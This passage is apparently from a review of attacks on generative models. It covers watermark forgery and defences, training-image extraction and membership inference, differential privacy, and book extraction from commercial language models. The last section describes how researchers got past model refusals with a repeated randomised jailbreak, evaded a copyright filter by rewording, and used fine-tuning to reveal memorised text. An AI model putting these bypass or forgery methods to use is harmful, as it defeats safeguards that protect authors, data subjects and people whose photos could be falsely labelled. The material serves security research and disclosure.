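SemBind nearly stopped imprinting on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, but more than half of the reprompted forgeries based on user prompts still passed detection. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between user prompts and COCO prompts to the masker's training data, which was 88% COCO. The codes of unrelated pictures differed in only 429 bits on average for user prompts, compared with 509 for COCO. The masks for user prompts therefore agree in 58% of places, which can be enough for the majority vote to recover the watermark.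 Training on a broader range of prompts might help.

The defence only slightly reduced the robustness of Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. It reduced PRC's robustness more. After a set of ordinary distortions, the detector recognised 94.0% of genuine pictures from user prompts, compared with 99.5% without the defence.

Zhang and colleagues also considered adaptive attackers. An attacker who trained a separate masker on the same data with the same settings got codes that differed from the provider's in about half the bits, which is no better than guessing. An attacker who pasted a harmless picture over a forgery had to cover roughly nine-tenths of the forgery before the resulting code came close to the harmless picture's.

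Neither test covers a forger who chooses a marked picture that matches his target. To discredit a photograph of a politician at a rally, he can ask the provider's model for a picture of a politician at a rally and imprint its mark on the photograph. The two codes should then be much closer than in the tests, which paired unrelated subjects. If the mark identifies customers, it would lead back to his account, but he may only want the photograph to be labeled "AI-generated".

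The masker may have another weak point because its first stage, DINOv2, is public and only the later layers are secret. If a perturbation made DINOv2 return the same embedding for the forgery as for the marked picture, the secret layers would give both the same code. MIRAGE already perturbs photographs to change embeddings from DINOv2 and similar models, though for a different purpose. A forger would need to match the embedding this closely while keeping the copied noise intact, and whether that is possible remains to be tested.

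### Binding generation to a secret matrix

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CSGuard*, try to prevent the forger from recovering the right noise in the first place. The provider gives each customer a secret matrix A with fewer rows than columns, so that multiplying a latent code by A gives a shorter list of numbers. Partway through generation, the program multiplies its current estimate of the clean code by A and records the result, y. At each later step, it adjusts the new estimate z so that it still gives y:

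z′ = z − A⁺(Az − y)

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, and the formula makes the smallest change to z that satisfies the condition. During detection, the provider applies the same kind of correction while running the steps backwards, which keeps the reversed path close to the original. A forger without A follows a different path and arrives at different noise.

Lai and colleagues report that reprompting succeeded every time against Gaussian Shading but only 28.12% of the time against CSGuard. CSGuard's detector still recognised all the genuine pictures, with 96% of message bits correct in those pictures compared with 70% in forgeries. Giving the attacker a close approximation of CSGuard's matrix raised the success rate only to 37.5%.

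These figures probably rest on very few pictures. All the success rates in the paper's main tests are multiples of 1/32, up to rounding, so 28.12% most likely means 9 forgeries out of 32. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 45%. The forger's success also appeared to vary between 9% and 28% with the number of generation steps, but much of that variation may be chance.

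Stronger protection damages the watermark. When Lai and colleagues started the correction at an earlier step, the forger's success fell almost to zero, but eventually so did the detection of genuine pictures. They also acknowledge that CSGuard is vulnerable to an attacker who has the provider's own model. Any service that runs an open model is therefore exposed, because anyone can download that model.

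### What a copy loses

A forger who uses a different model from the provider's cannot copy the noise perfectly. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, treat the loss as a problem in rate-distortion theory, which studies how accurately someone can reconstruct a signal from a limited amount of information. For a Gaussian signal with variance σ², a reconstruction with mean squared error D needs at least

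R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

bits per entry. Normally, more information makes the error as small as one likes. Lee and colleagues argue that a forger faces a floor:

D ≥ D_irr + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I_pen))

D_irr measures how differently the two models interpret the same picture. I_pen is the information the forger loses because of this mismatch, and it grows with D_irr. As R grows, the second term approaches zero but D_irr remains.

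The formula, taken literally, cannot hold for every attacker. With no information (R = 0), it gives an error of at least σ² + 2D_irr, but an attacker who guessed zero for every entry would have an error of σ². It also adds a divergence between probability distributions to a squared error, which are different kinds of quantity. Lee and colleagues call the framework an abstraction rather than an exact description of inversion. The idea that a mismatched model limits the copy is sensible, but their measurements support it better than the theorem does.

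One test compared the original noise with the noise that the provider and a forger each recovered from images marked by Gaussian Shading. For Stable Diffusion XL, the mean squared error was 0.43 for the provider and 1.24 for a forger using Stable Diffusion 2.1. If all the noise has variance 1, two unrelated samples would give an error of 2. Under the same assumption, the forger gets about 62% of the signs right, compared with about 79% for the provider. A forger can therefore lose most of the detail in the noise and still get the watermark bits right after the majority vote.

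A provider can use this lost detail to recognise forgeries. Lee and colleagues measure how closely the recovered noise matches the original's direction and how much its local patterns have changed. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen genuine picture above a randomly chosen forgery. With different models, the direction measure's AUC was usually above 0.99. Tamim and colleagues saw a similar effect in their small replication, where forgeries fell between unmarked and genuine pictures.

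The detector did worse when the forger had the provider's own model. Lee and colleagues write that the AUC stayed above 0.955 for direction and 0.928 for local patterns, but this holds only for reprompting with Stable Diffusion 2.1. The AUC for local patterns fell as low as 0.905 with imprinting on the same model. With reprompting on Stable Diffusion 3, the AUC fell as low as 0.919 for direction and 0.804 for local patterns. Even at an AUC of 0.9, a service that checks millions of pictures would reject many genuine ones if it set a threshold that catches most forgeries.

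The comparison requires the original noise, so the provider has to store that noise, or at least the random seed that produced it, for every picture. It could also store a compact description of each picture and use it to check whether it made a given one. This would catch a forged watermark on a moon landing picture without any analysis of noise, but it raises the storage and privacy problems that watermarks were meant to avoid.

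Forgers will probably get better copies as public models improve. Lee and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3, whose latent codes hold more detail, worked better for forgery than its predecessor. When the provider used Stable Diffusion 2.1, forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 3 succeeded 97% of the time on Tree-Ring and 99% on Gaussian Shading.

### Text watermarks and unintended fingerprints

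Text has no starting noise to copy. In a common design, a secret function of the preceding tokens marks part of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. The detector counts them and calculates

score = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where g is the number of green tokens, T is the length of the text, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If γ is a quarter, a person who writes 200 tokens should use about 50 green ones. A text with 90 would score 6.5, far beyond what chance would produce.

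In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev learned a watermark's rules from a model's answers. Tokens that follow a given context more often in watermarked text than in ordinary text are probably the "green" tokens that the watermark favours. An attacker with enough of these statistics can make their own model favour the same tokens to produce new text that the provider's detector accepts. Jovanović and colleagues report an average success rate of over 80% for less than $50.

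An attacker who forges a text watermark by learning its rule has to query the provider many times, whereas Müller and colleagues' attacker needs one picture. But an attacker who has learned the rule can apply it to any text. Changing the secret key regularly would limit how much the attacker can learn, but the detector would then have to test each text against every key, which raises the chance of a false match.

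Researchers also try to identify a picture's source without any watermark. Image generators leave slight regularities in their output, such as an unusual balance of frequencies, and a classifier can use this fingerprint to predict which model made a picture. A forger can mount an ordinary targeted attack on the classifier, perturbing a picture until the classifier attributes it to the model he has chosen. No secret key protects the fingerprint, so the forger can succeed if he knows the classifier or can transfer an attack to it.

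A 2025 study, *Smudged Fingerprints*, tested 14 fingerprinting methods on pictures from 12 generators. Forging a fingerprint was harder than erasing one, and the success of forgery varied considerably with the model the attacker wanted to blame. No method was both accurate and robust in every threat model tested. Fingerprints may still help an investigator choose which company to ask about a picture, but they are poor grounds for a public accusation.

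### SynthID and its public detector

Google's SynthID is the best-known watermark in commercial use. In April 2026, a claim appeared that its mark could be copied onto other content, which Google disputes. The attacks on Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading do not resolve this dispute, because they depend on a mark in the starting noise, and a successful attack on one design is little evidence that another is vulnerable.

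A public detector for SynthID followed in October 2026. It lets journalists and others check a picture without asking Google. It should also make claims of forgery easier to verify, since anyone who says they have forged the watermark can submit their forgeries for everyone to see. But it also lets forgers learn which of their attempts have worked, which Müller and colleagues' attacker did not need but would have found useful.

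The detector reportedly has a daily query limit, which slows down gradient estimation by querying. The limit hinders an attacker less if they already have a method that sometimes works and only want to pick the best of a few candidates.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that the SynthID detector flagged five images that appeared to be real. These were likely ordinary errors, which a detector will make when it checks large numbers of pictures, and the finding did not show that anyone had forged a SynthID watermark. Someone whose genuine photograph is flagged suffers much the same harm whether the cause was a forger or a mistake, and she cannot tell which from the label alone.

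## Recovering training images from image generators

Besides the watermark a provider adds on purpose, a model's pictures can carry information about the training data that nobody meant to release. This harms the people whose data the model was trained on, such as a patient whose retina scan went into a medical dataset or a photographer whose portrait the model can reproduce. They rarely know which models used their pictures, so they depend on the developer, who is the defender here. The developer chooses the data and the training method before the attacker acts, and can add filters later only to a model it runs itself.

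### Ranking pictures by a discriminator's score

*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis et al., 2017) presented the first membership inference attacks on generative models. A classifier returns confidence scores, which tend to be higher for examples it saw in training, but a generator returns only pictures. Hayes and colleagues therefore used the GAN's discriminator. Their attacker has a collection of pictures and knows that n of them were in the training set. The attacker scores every picture with the discriminator and predicts that the n highest-scoring pictures are the training images.

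An attacker without access to the discriminator trains a new GAN, using the generator's outputs as the "real" examples. If the original model overfitted, its outputs resemble its training images, so the new discriminator will tend to score those training images highly too. The table shows the percentage of training images that each attack identified.

| Attack | Faces | Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Retina scans |
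|---|---|---|---|
| Using the model's own discriminator | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Training a new GAN on the outputs | 40 | 37 | 22 |
| The same, knowing 30% of members and non-members | 60 | 58 | 81 |
| Guessing | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The models with perfect scores had badly overfitted. The face model, for example, was trained on only about 1,300 pictures and went through them hundreds of times. With BEGAN, another GAN design, the attacker identified only 19% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, even with access to its discriminator. The 37% in the table means that about 3,800 of the 6,000 pictures the attacker named were wrong.

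### Access and the closest imitation

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, sorted attackers by what they can reach: the outputs alone, the latent code as well, the generator's weights, or the whole model including the discriminator. For the first three they proposed one attack, which looks for the generator's closest imitation of a picture x:

L(x) = min over z: distance(x, G(z))

A small L(x) suggests that x was in the training set. A no-box attacker uses the closest match to x among the outputs he has. An attacker who controls the latent code z can search for a value that gives a closer match, and if he also has the weights, he can use the gradient to guide the search.

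A plain face on a plain background is easy for any generator to imitate, so Chen and colleagues subtracted the distance achieved by a reference generator trained on other pictures:

L_cal(x) = L(x) − L_ref(x)

Suppose the target and reference generators both come within 0.1 of a plain face, but only within 0.3 and 0.5, respectively, of an unusual one. Subtracting the reference distance from the target distance gives calibrated scores of 0 for the plain face and −0.2 for the unusual face. The lower score makes the unusual face more likely to be a training image, although its raw distance from the target is larger.

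The next table shows how well each attack ranked members above non-members, measured by AUC, for models trained on 20,000 celebrity photographs. The last row shows results for earlier attacks.

| What the attacker has | GAN (PGGAN) | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Control of the latent code | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| The generator's weights | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| The whole model | 0.91 | 0.90 |

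The VAE probably leaked more because it is trained to reconstruct every training picture. The size of the training set mattered even more than the attacker's access to the model. Before calibration, the outputs-only attack on the GAN scored 0.99 with 512 training pictures and 0.51, barely better than guessing, with 20,000. These results date from when GANs were small, but the ordering by access is still a useful guide to what a developer risks by releasing each part of a model.

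### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an attacker has 1,000,000 candidate pictures, of which 1,000 were in the training set. One attack flags 60% of the training pictures, but also 40% of the others. That gives 600 correct flags and 399,600 false ones, so about one flag in 670 is correct. A second attack flags only 1% of the training pictures, but just 0.001% of the others. That gives 10 correct flags and about 10 false ones.

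On a test set split evenly between members and non-members, the first attack is 60% accurate and the second 50.5%, but only the second gives the attacker reason to believe anything about a particular person.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argued for counting the training-set members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, which *LeakBoost* (2026) describes as the convention in recent work. Carlini and colleagues examined a simple attack on a classifier that labels a picture a member when the model's loss on it is low. The attack was 60% accurate but good only at recognising non-members, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members.

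Carlini and colleagues also built a stronger attack, LiRA. The attacker trains many models of his own, some with the picture x and some without, and records each one's loss on x. He fits a Gaussian curve to each group of losses and then compares how well the two curves explain the target model's loss:

Λ = p(loss | x in the training set) / p(loss | x not in the training set)

Like the calibration in GAN-Leaks, this attack accounts for some pictures being easy or hard for every model. It found ten times as many training-set members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates, but training the many models it needs takes a lot of compute.

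A weak attack can still be useful for testing a whole collection. *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (2019) proposes that regulators test sets of records, with the developer as the party guarded against. If a regulator tests 1,000 pictures from one archive with an attack that flags 60% of training pictures and 40% of others, it should get about 600 hits if the developer used them all and about 400 if the developer used none. If errors are independent, either count would typically vary by only about 15. But the regulator needs similar pictures that the developer certainly did not use, to measure the false-positive rate for pictures of this kind.

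A developer accused of training on a particular picture may also be able to dispute the claim. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to do this by constructing models that are equivalent to the developer's model for the purposes of membership inference. The method worked for at least 87.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and for 95.7% against LiRA and another attack designed for low false-positive rates.

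### Extracting pictures from diffusion models

A near-exact copy of a photograph is much harder to explain away. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, adapted a method that researchers had already used on language models. Their attacker can send any prompt but cannot control the starting noise, and he knows the captions of some training pictures. Against Stable Diffusion v1.4, which had a public training set, the attack ran as follows:

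1. Compute CLIP embeddings for all 160 million training pictures, find near-duplicates, and take the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated ones.
2. Generate 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all.
3. Flag a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures are nearly identical to one another.
4. Compare the flagged pictures with the training set.

The third step needs no access to the training data. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so a cluster of near-identical ones suggests that the model is reproducing a training image. The researchers first compared whole pictures, but many unrelated pictures matched because they shared a grey background. They then divided each picture into 16 tiles and measured the distance between two pictures by their least similar pair of tiles.

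In the last step, a generated picture a counted as a copy of a training picture b if

√(Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d) ≤ 0.15

where d is the number of pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The attack extracted 94 pictures by this test. The researchers found 13 more by eye and give the total as 109, although the two figures add up to 107. Either way, about three captions in 10,000 gave up a picture. Of the extracted pictures, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that did not permit free use.

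The researchers also extracted 23 pictures from Google's Imagen, using its 1,000 most duplicated captions. They call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but for Stable Diffusion they used the top 350,000 captions. A second test, on the most unusual pictures in each training set, is better evidence that Imagen memorised more. They recovered 3 of 500 from Imagen, all of which appeared only once in the data, and none of 10,000 from Stable Diffusion. Imagen was larger and had trained for longer on fewer pictures.

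### What duplication does

A diffusion model trains on squared error, so its best estimate of a clean picture is an average over the training pictures that fit the caption and the noisy input. When the input is almost pure noise, the estimate depends mostly on the caption. Thousands of pictures fit "a dog", but if a caption appears with only one photograph, the average is that photograph, whatever the starting noise.

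In theory, a perfectly trained network would reproduce every picture with a unique caption. Stable Diffusion had 890 million weights for 160 million pictures, fewer than six per picture, so it could not store most of them. A photograph with 100 copies in the training set comes up 100 times as often as one that appears once, and an error on it adds 100 times as much to the total loss. Training therefore favours storing the duplicated photograph.

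Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. This proportion overstates the role of duplication because the search began with duplicated pictures. Pictures can also be extracted without duplication, since three of those extracted from Imagen appeared only once in its training set.

To study memorisation without captions, the researchers trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 small pictures, and generated about a million pictures in total. A fixed distance threshold didn't work because pictures of blue sky are all close to one another. So they divided each generated picture's distance to its nearest training picture by half its average distance to the 50 nearest. A memorised picture that is 0.07 from its original and 0.2 from the other nearby training pictures scores 0.7, while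 a patch of sky that is 0.06 from dozens of training pictures scores about 2.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" reports finding 1,280 CIFAR-10 training pictures, 2.5% of the dataset, among the combined outputs of 16 diffusion models. This was a check on memorisation rather than an attack, because it involved searching the training set directly. Two published diffusion models reproduced 232 and 301 pictures in a million attempts each, compared with 49 to 150 for five GANs. One likely reason is that a GAN's generator never receives a training picture, only the discriminator's gradients. The two kinds of model still tended to copy the same pictures. Of the 361 pictures copied by GANs, 244 were also among the 1,280 copied by diffusion models, when chance would give about 10.

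Membership inference worked on many more pictures than extraction did. LiRA recognised 44% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% when averaged over several draws of noise and over mirrored copies. In the example with a million candidates, it would correctly flag 440 members and wrongly flag about 1,000 other pictures. Leakage also rose as one model's pictures improved during training, and the share of members recognised at a 1% false-positive rate grew from 7% to nearly 100%.

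An attacker who already has part of a picture can also try to reconstruct the rest. Nasr and colleagues masked the left half of CIFAR-10 pictures, had a model fill in the missing half 5,000 times, and used membership inference to pick the best attempts. These were much closer to the original when the model had trained on it.

### Removing duplicates and filtering outputs

Removing duplicates takes one pass over the data and may save training time. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of reproduced pictures fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger benefit for models like Stable Diffusion, where extraction depended more on duplication.

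Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. His attack needed several orders of magnitude fewer runs of the network because a memorised picture can appear after a single denoising step. Even systems trained on deduplicated data produced what he calls template verbatims, in which the model reproduces most of a training picture but changes part of it. For example, an online shop might use one photograph of a car seat for dozens of printed covers. Such pictures may differ too much for a duplicate detector to remove them but still teach the model the same template.

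Newer models seem to copy less exactly. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) describes a template from Stable Diffusion 1.4 that Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer fully reproduced. The output still showed a person in the same pose, and the researchers could match it to the original photograph because they already knew the template. Someone without that knowledge would probably have missed the match. Failing to find copies in a new model is therefore weak evidence that it has none, especially if its training set is secret.

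A provider can also compare each output with the training set and withhold near-copies. This requires searching millions of embeddings for every output, and a threshold loose enough to catch templates will also block some original work. Refusals can also leak information, because if the filter blocks only copies of training pictures, an attacker who gets a refusal learns that the prompt produced a copy.

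*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes extracting training images from fine-tuned models that people share online, and notes that defences applied during generation do not hinder an attacker who has the weights. Leaving out risky training pictures is also impractical when there are only a few. Someone who fine-tunes a model on twenty of an illustrator's drawings to imitate the style, then posts the model online, may therefore expose the drawings too.

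Other defences change how the model is trained. *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) splits the data among several models, skips some images based on their training loss, and combines the models. Such methods can reduce copying, but they do not provably limit what an attacker can learn.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a limit. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

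P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one person's picture can then change the probability of any outcome only by a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. It follows that no membership inference attack, however clever, can beat

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly flag at most 0.27% of members. In the earlier example, that is fewer than 3 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. With ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the formula no longer limits how many members the attack can identify at that false-positive rate.

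Developers usually achieve this with a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, the program computes a separate gradient for every training example, shortens any that exceed a set length, then sums all the gradients and adds random noise. The shortening limits how much one picture can influence the weights, and the noise hides the remaining influence.

In early tests, differentially private training severely reduced image quality when the noise was strong enough to give a meaningful guarantee. Hayes and colleagues tried a variant that adds noise inside the discriminator. At ε = 1.5 their attack did no better than guessing, but any ε below 10 gave very bad pictures, and at 28.3 the attack was 85% accurate. Chen and colleagues could keep their faces presentable only with so little noise that ε exceeded 10 billion, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Their training was also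 ten times slower. The noise still reduced the AUC of their white-box attack from 0.68 to 0.59, so it gave some practical protection against that attack. When Nasr and colleagues tried private training on CIFAR-10 diffusion models, it failed to converge even with ε at around 50, though they cite other work that trained small models privately without much loss of quality.

Differential privacy protects one record at a time, so duplicates weaken the guarantee. If a photograph appears 100 times in the training data, removing every copy can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e^(100ε). To protect people rather than individual files, a developer has to remove duplicates before training or treat everything from one person as a single record.

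Developers can also measure leakage by planting "canaries", artificial pictures that they add to the training data and test for afterwards. Nasr and colleagues used images of random noise as canaries, and some reached the highest possible score on their leakage measure after being inserted twice. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) warns that canaries may underestimate leakage in models that leak less.

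### Generators without captions, video and sound

The attack on Stable Diffusion relied on known captions. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that models without prompts are harder to attack because nothing steers them towards a memorised picture. *Responsible Diffusion* describes a method called SIDE, in which the attacker trains a classifier on the model's own outputs and uses its labels in place of captions to guide generation. The lack of a prompt therefore makes an attack harder, but developers should not rely on it as a defence.

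Researchers have also begun to study copying in video diffusion models, and *Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two such studies. Copying is harder to define in video, because a generated clip can repeat one frame of a film with different movement, or repeat the movement with a different actor. A test that compares frames would detect only the first kind of copy.

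None of the experiments described above involved sound, so their rates are weak evidence of how often music or speech generators copy. The method should work for those generators too, since they also use diffusion or produce tokens one at a time. An attacker could request the same song description hundreds of times and look for clusters among the outputs. The measure of similarity would have to change, because a melody moved up by a semitone is the same tune to a listener, but a comparison of the two waveforms would show almost nothing in common. Hit songs would be the obvious place to start, since they are likely to appear in a training set many times as remasters, compilations and live versions.

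With speech, people may care less about a particular clip than about whether a company used their voice at all. In Chen and colleagues' tests on faces, a white-box attack on PGGAN had an AUC of 0.54 when the training set was a random selection of photographs, and 0.59 when it included either all of a person's photographs or none. A narrator with hours of recordings in a dataset resembles the second case, so detecting that a model has trained on her voice may be easier than detecting any single recording.

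## Recovering books from commercial language models

A language model that copies a novel has to get some 80,000 words right, one token after another, while an image generator that copies a photograph has to produce only one picture. Commercial language models also usually have filters and training meant to prevent such copying. In this threat model, the defender is an author or publisher who doesn't want people to extract the book. The attacker is a paying customer who has black-box access and cannot see token probabilities. The company that runs the model controls the safeguards.

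### What counts as memorised text

A passage is memorised if the model's weights store it in some form, and extractable if someone can make the model output it. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that extracting a passage proves the model memorised it, but a passage that nobody has managed to extract may still be memorised. Extraction therefore gives a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

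The standard test takes 100 tokens of known training text, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words, long enough to make a lucky match very unlikely. The result also depends on how often the tester tries. In a definition that Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, take from earlier work, a passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n attempts have a probability of at least p of producing the exact continuation at least once. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, this means

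1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

With q = 0.01, an attacker needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Exact matching is too strict a test for a whole book. A model that picks the right token 99% of the time has a 61% chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right, but only about one chance in 23,000 of getting 1,000 in a row right. A book with one wrong word on every page would fail the test but still be a copy, so researchers who study book extraction look for near-verbatim text, meaning long matching passages with only small differences.

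The standard test also requires the tester to have the passage already. A novelist can use it to check whether a model has memorised her novel, but an attacker can't use it to obtain text he doesn't have. To find unknown text, he has to generate a lot of output and work out which parts are memorised. Carlini and others did this with GPT-2 in 2021, using membership inference to pick out likely candidates, and recovered hundreds of training passages, some rare or sensitive.

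Chat models are harder to test because they are trained to answer a prompt rather than continue it. In 2023, Nasr and others overcame this in an early version of ChatGPT with a simple, repetitive prompt unrelated to the text the model produced. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 tokens exactly matched a large collection of text that was probably similar to the training data. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

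### From an opening sentence to a whole book

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Their attacker knows only a book's first sentence or two, which anyone can read in a bookshop, and tries to get the rest from the model.

In the first phase, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening and asked it to continue word for word. They went on to the second phase if one unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the part they had held back. In the second phase, they gave the model no more of the book's text and repeatedly asked it to continue, often hundreds of times, until it refused, it produced an end-of-book message, or they reached the request limit.

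Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known jailbreak that sends many randomly altered versions of a request until one works. For the first Harry Potter book, this took 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. In early runs, a filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off Gemini's output during the second phase, and the researchers had to change their settings and wording to avoid it. Grok refused only once, partway through *1984*.

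The researchers measured success as follows:

1. Find runs of words that appear in the same order in the book and the output.
2. Join runs that are no more than two words apart, and discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and discard any result shorter than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of matching words that remain by the length of the book.

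They call the result near-verbatim recall. If a model reproduces 115 words correctly with one wrong word in the middle, the measure counts all 115, but it ignores a perfect run of 60 words with no other matching text nearby. It also misses passages that the model produces out of order, so it mostly errs by underestimating recall.

### Results by model and book

The tests covered fourteen books. Thirteen came out long before the models' training data ends, and eleven of those are still in copyright in the United States. The fourteenth was a control, a novel published in July 2025 that should not be in any model's training data. The first phase failed with every model on both the control and *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012. The table gives near-verbatim recall for the other twelve books, in percent.

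| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | not run | 9.4 | 14.8 |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 3.9 | 74.0 | 69.0 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
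| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8 | first phase failed | 0 | 0 |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1 | first phase failed | 0.1 | 0 |

The paper's summary gives slightly higher figures for the first Harry Potter book, including 95.8% for Claude and 76.8% for Gemini. Either way, Claude reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them in copyright. About three-quarters of the results in the table are below 10%, even though the researchers mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily. Results for an average book would probably be lower.

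Low scores have different causes. Claude's run on *Goblet of Fire* ended at its limit of 600 requests. By then Claude had written 96,703 words, 70,660 of which matched the book, so a longer run might well have recovered more. Gemini wrote only 5,721 words for *The Hobbit*, but 4,921 of them matched. Grok wrote 251,025 words for *A Game of Thrones*, of which 3,749 matched.

An attacker who doesn't own the book would have trouble telling these cases apart, because the unmatched text often reused the book's characters and plot. Someone who asked Grok for *A Game of Thrones* would have received a very long imitation containing a few pages of the original text.

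GPT-4.1's scores partly reflect its refusals. It always stopped early, usually at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter with that chapter's real first sentence and retried the requests GPT-4.1 had refused.

Ahmed and colleagues say that nobody should use their results to rank the models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model, mostly reported the best single run, and used the jailbreak only where they needed it. They chose the Gemini settings that worked best on the first Harry Potter book, which may help explain why Gemini did so much better on that book than on any other. The table shows that each model had memorised parts of particular books, but not that Claude had memorised more than GPT-4.1.

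Extracting the first Harry Potter book cost about $120 with Claude, $8.16 with Grok and $2.44 with Gemini. The Claude copy cost far more than a paperback and contained mistakes, and the Gemini copy was missing about a quarter of the book.

The researchers told the four companies about the problem in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November, but on 9 December the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have released newer models since, and these results don't show how much those models would reveal.

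### A customer who trains the model further

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used such services to train GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn plot summaries into full prose. They also trained DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, on the same task. A company that sells a writing assistant might want a model trained this way, so the provider has no obvious reason to refuse.

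The researchers cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at about half its length, in the original order. They fine-tuned the models to reproduce the excerpts from the summaries. They then tested the models on summaries of a book absent from the fine-tuning data, generating 100 outputs for each excerpt.

The researchers tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, they fine-tuned the models on other works by the same author, and for the other 51, only on novels by Haruki Murakami. If a model fine-tuned on Murakami reproduces a long passage from *Twilight*, it must have memorised the passage during its original training.

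Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. The fine-tuned models' longest runs exceeded 460 words. Liu and colleagues measured how much of a book the outputs covered by counting every word in a matching run of at least five words, after removing five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt. GPT-4o covered 7% of a book on average before fine-tuning. The three models covered an average of 35% after fine-tuning on the same author's works and 49% after fine-tuning on Murakami's. The paper's headline figure of 85–90% is for the books with the highest coverage.

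Two further tests suggest why fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels revealed about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did, while fine-tuning on computer-generated stories revealed much less. Liu and colleagues think that real books reactivate what the model learned from similar texts in its original training. They also tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose developer publishes versions from before and after chat training. Coverage reached 92% in the original model, fell to 10–25% in the chat version, and rose to 50–80% after fine-tuning on Murakami. This suggests that chat training hid the memorised text without erasing it.

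### What the reply disputes

Cooper, who co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, accepts that the longest runs are genuine extraction. Nobody disputes that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text, and Cooper had worked on an earlier study that used it to extract newspaper articles from ChatGPT. The criticism is mainly about the coverage figures.

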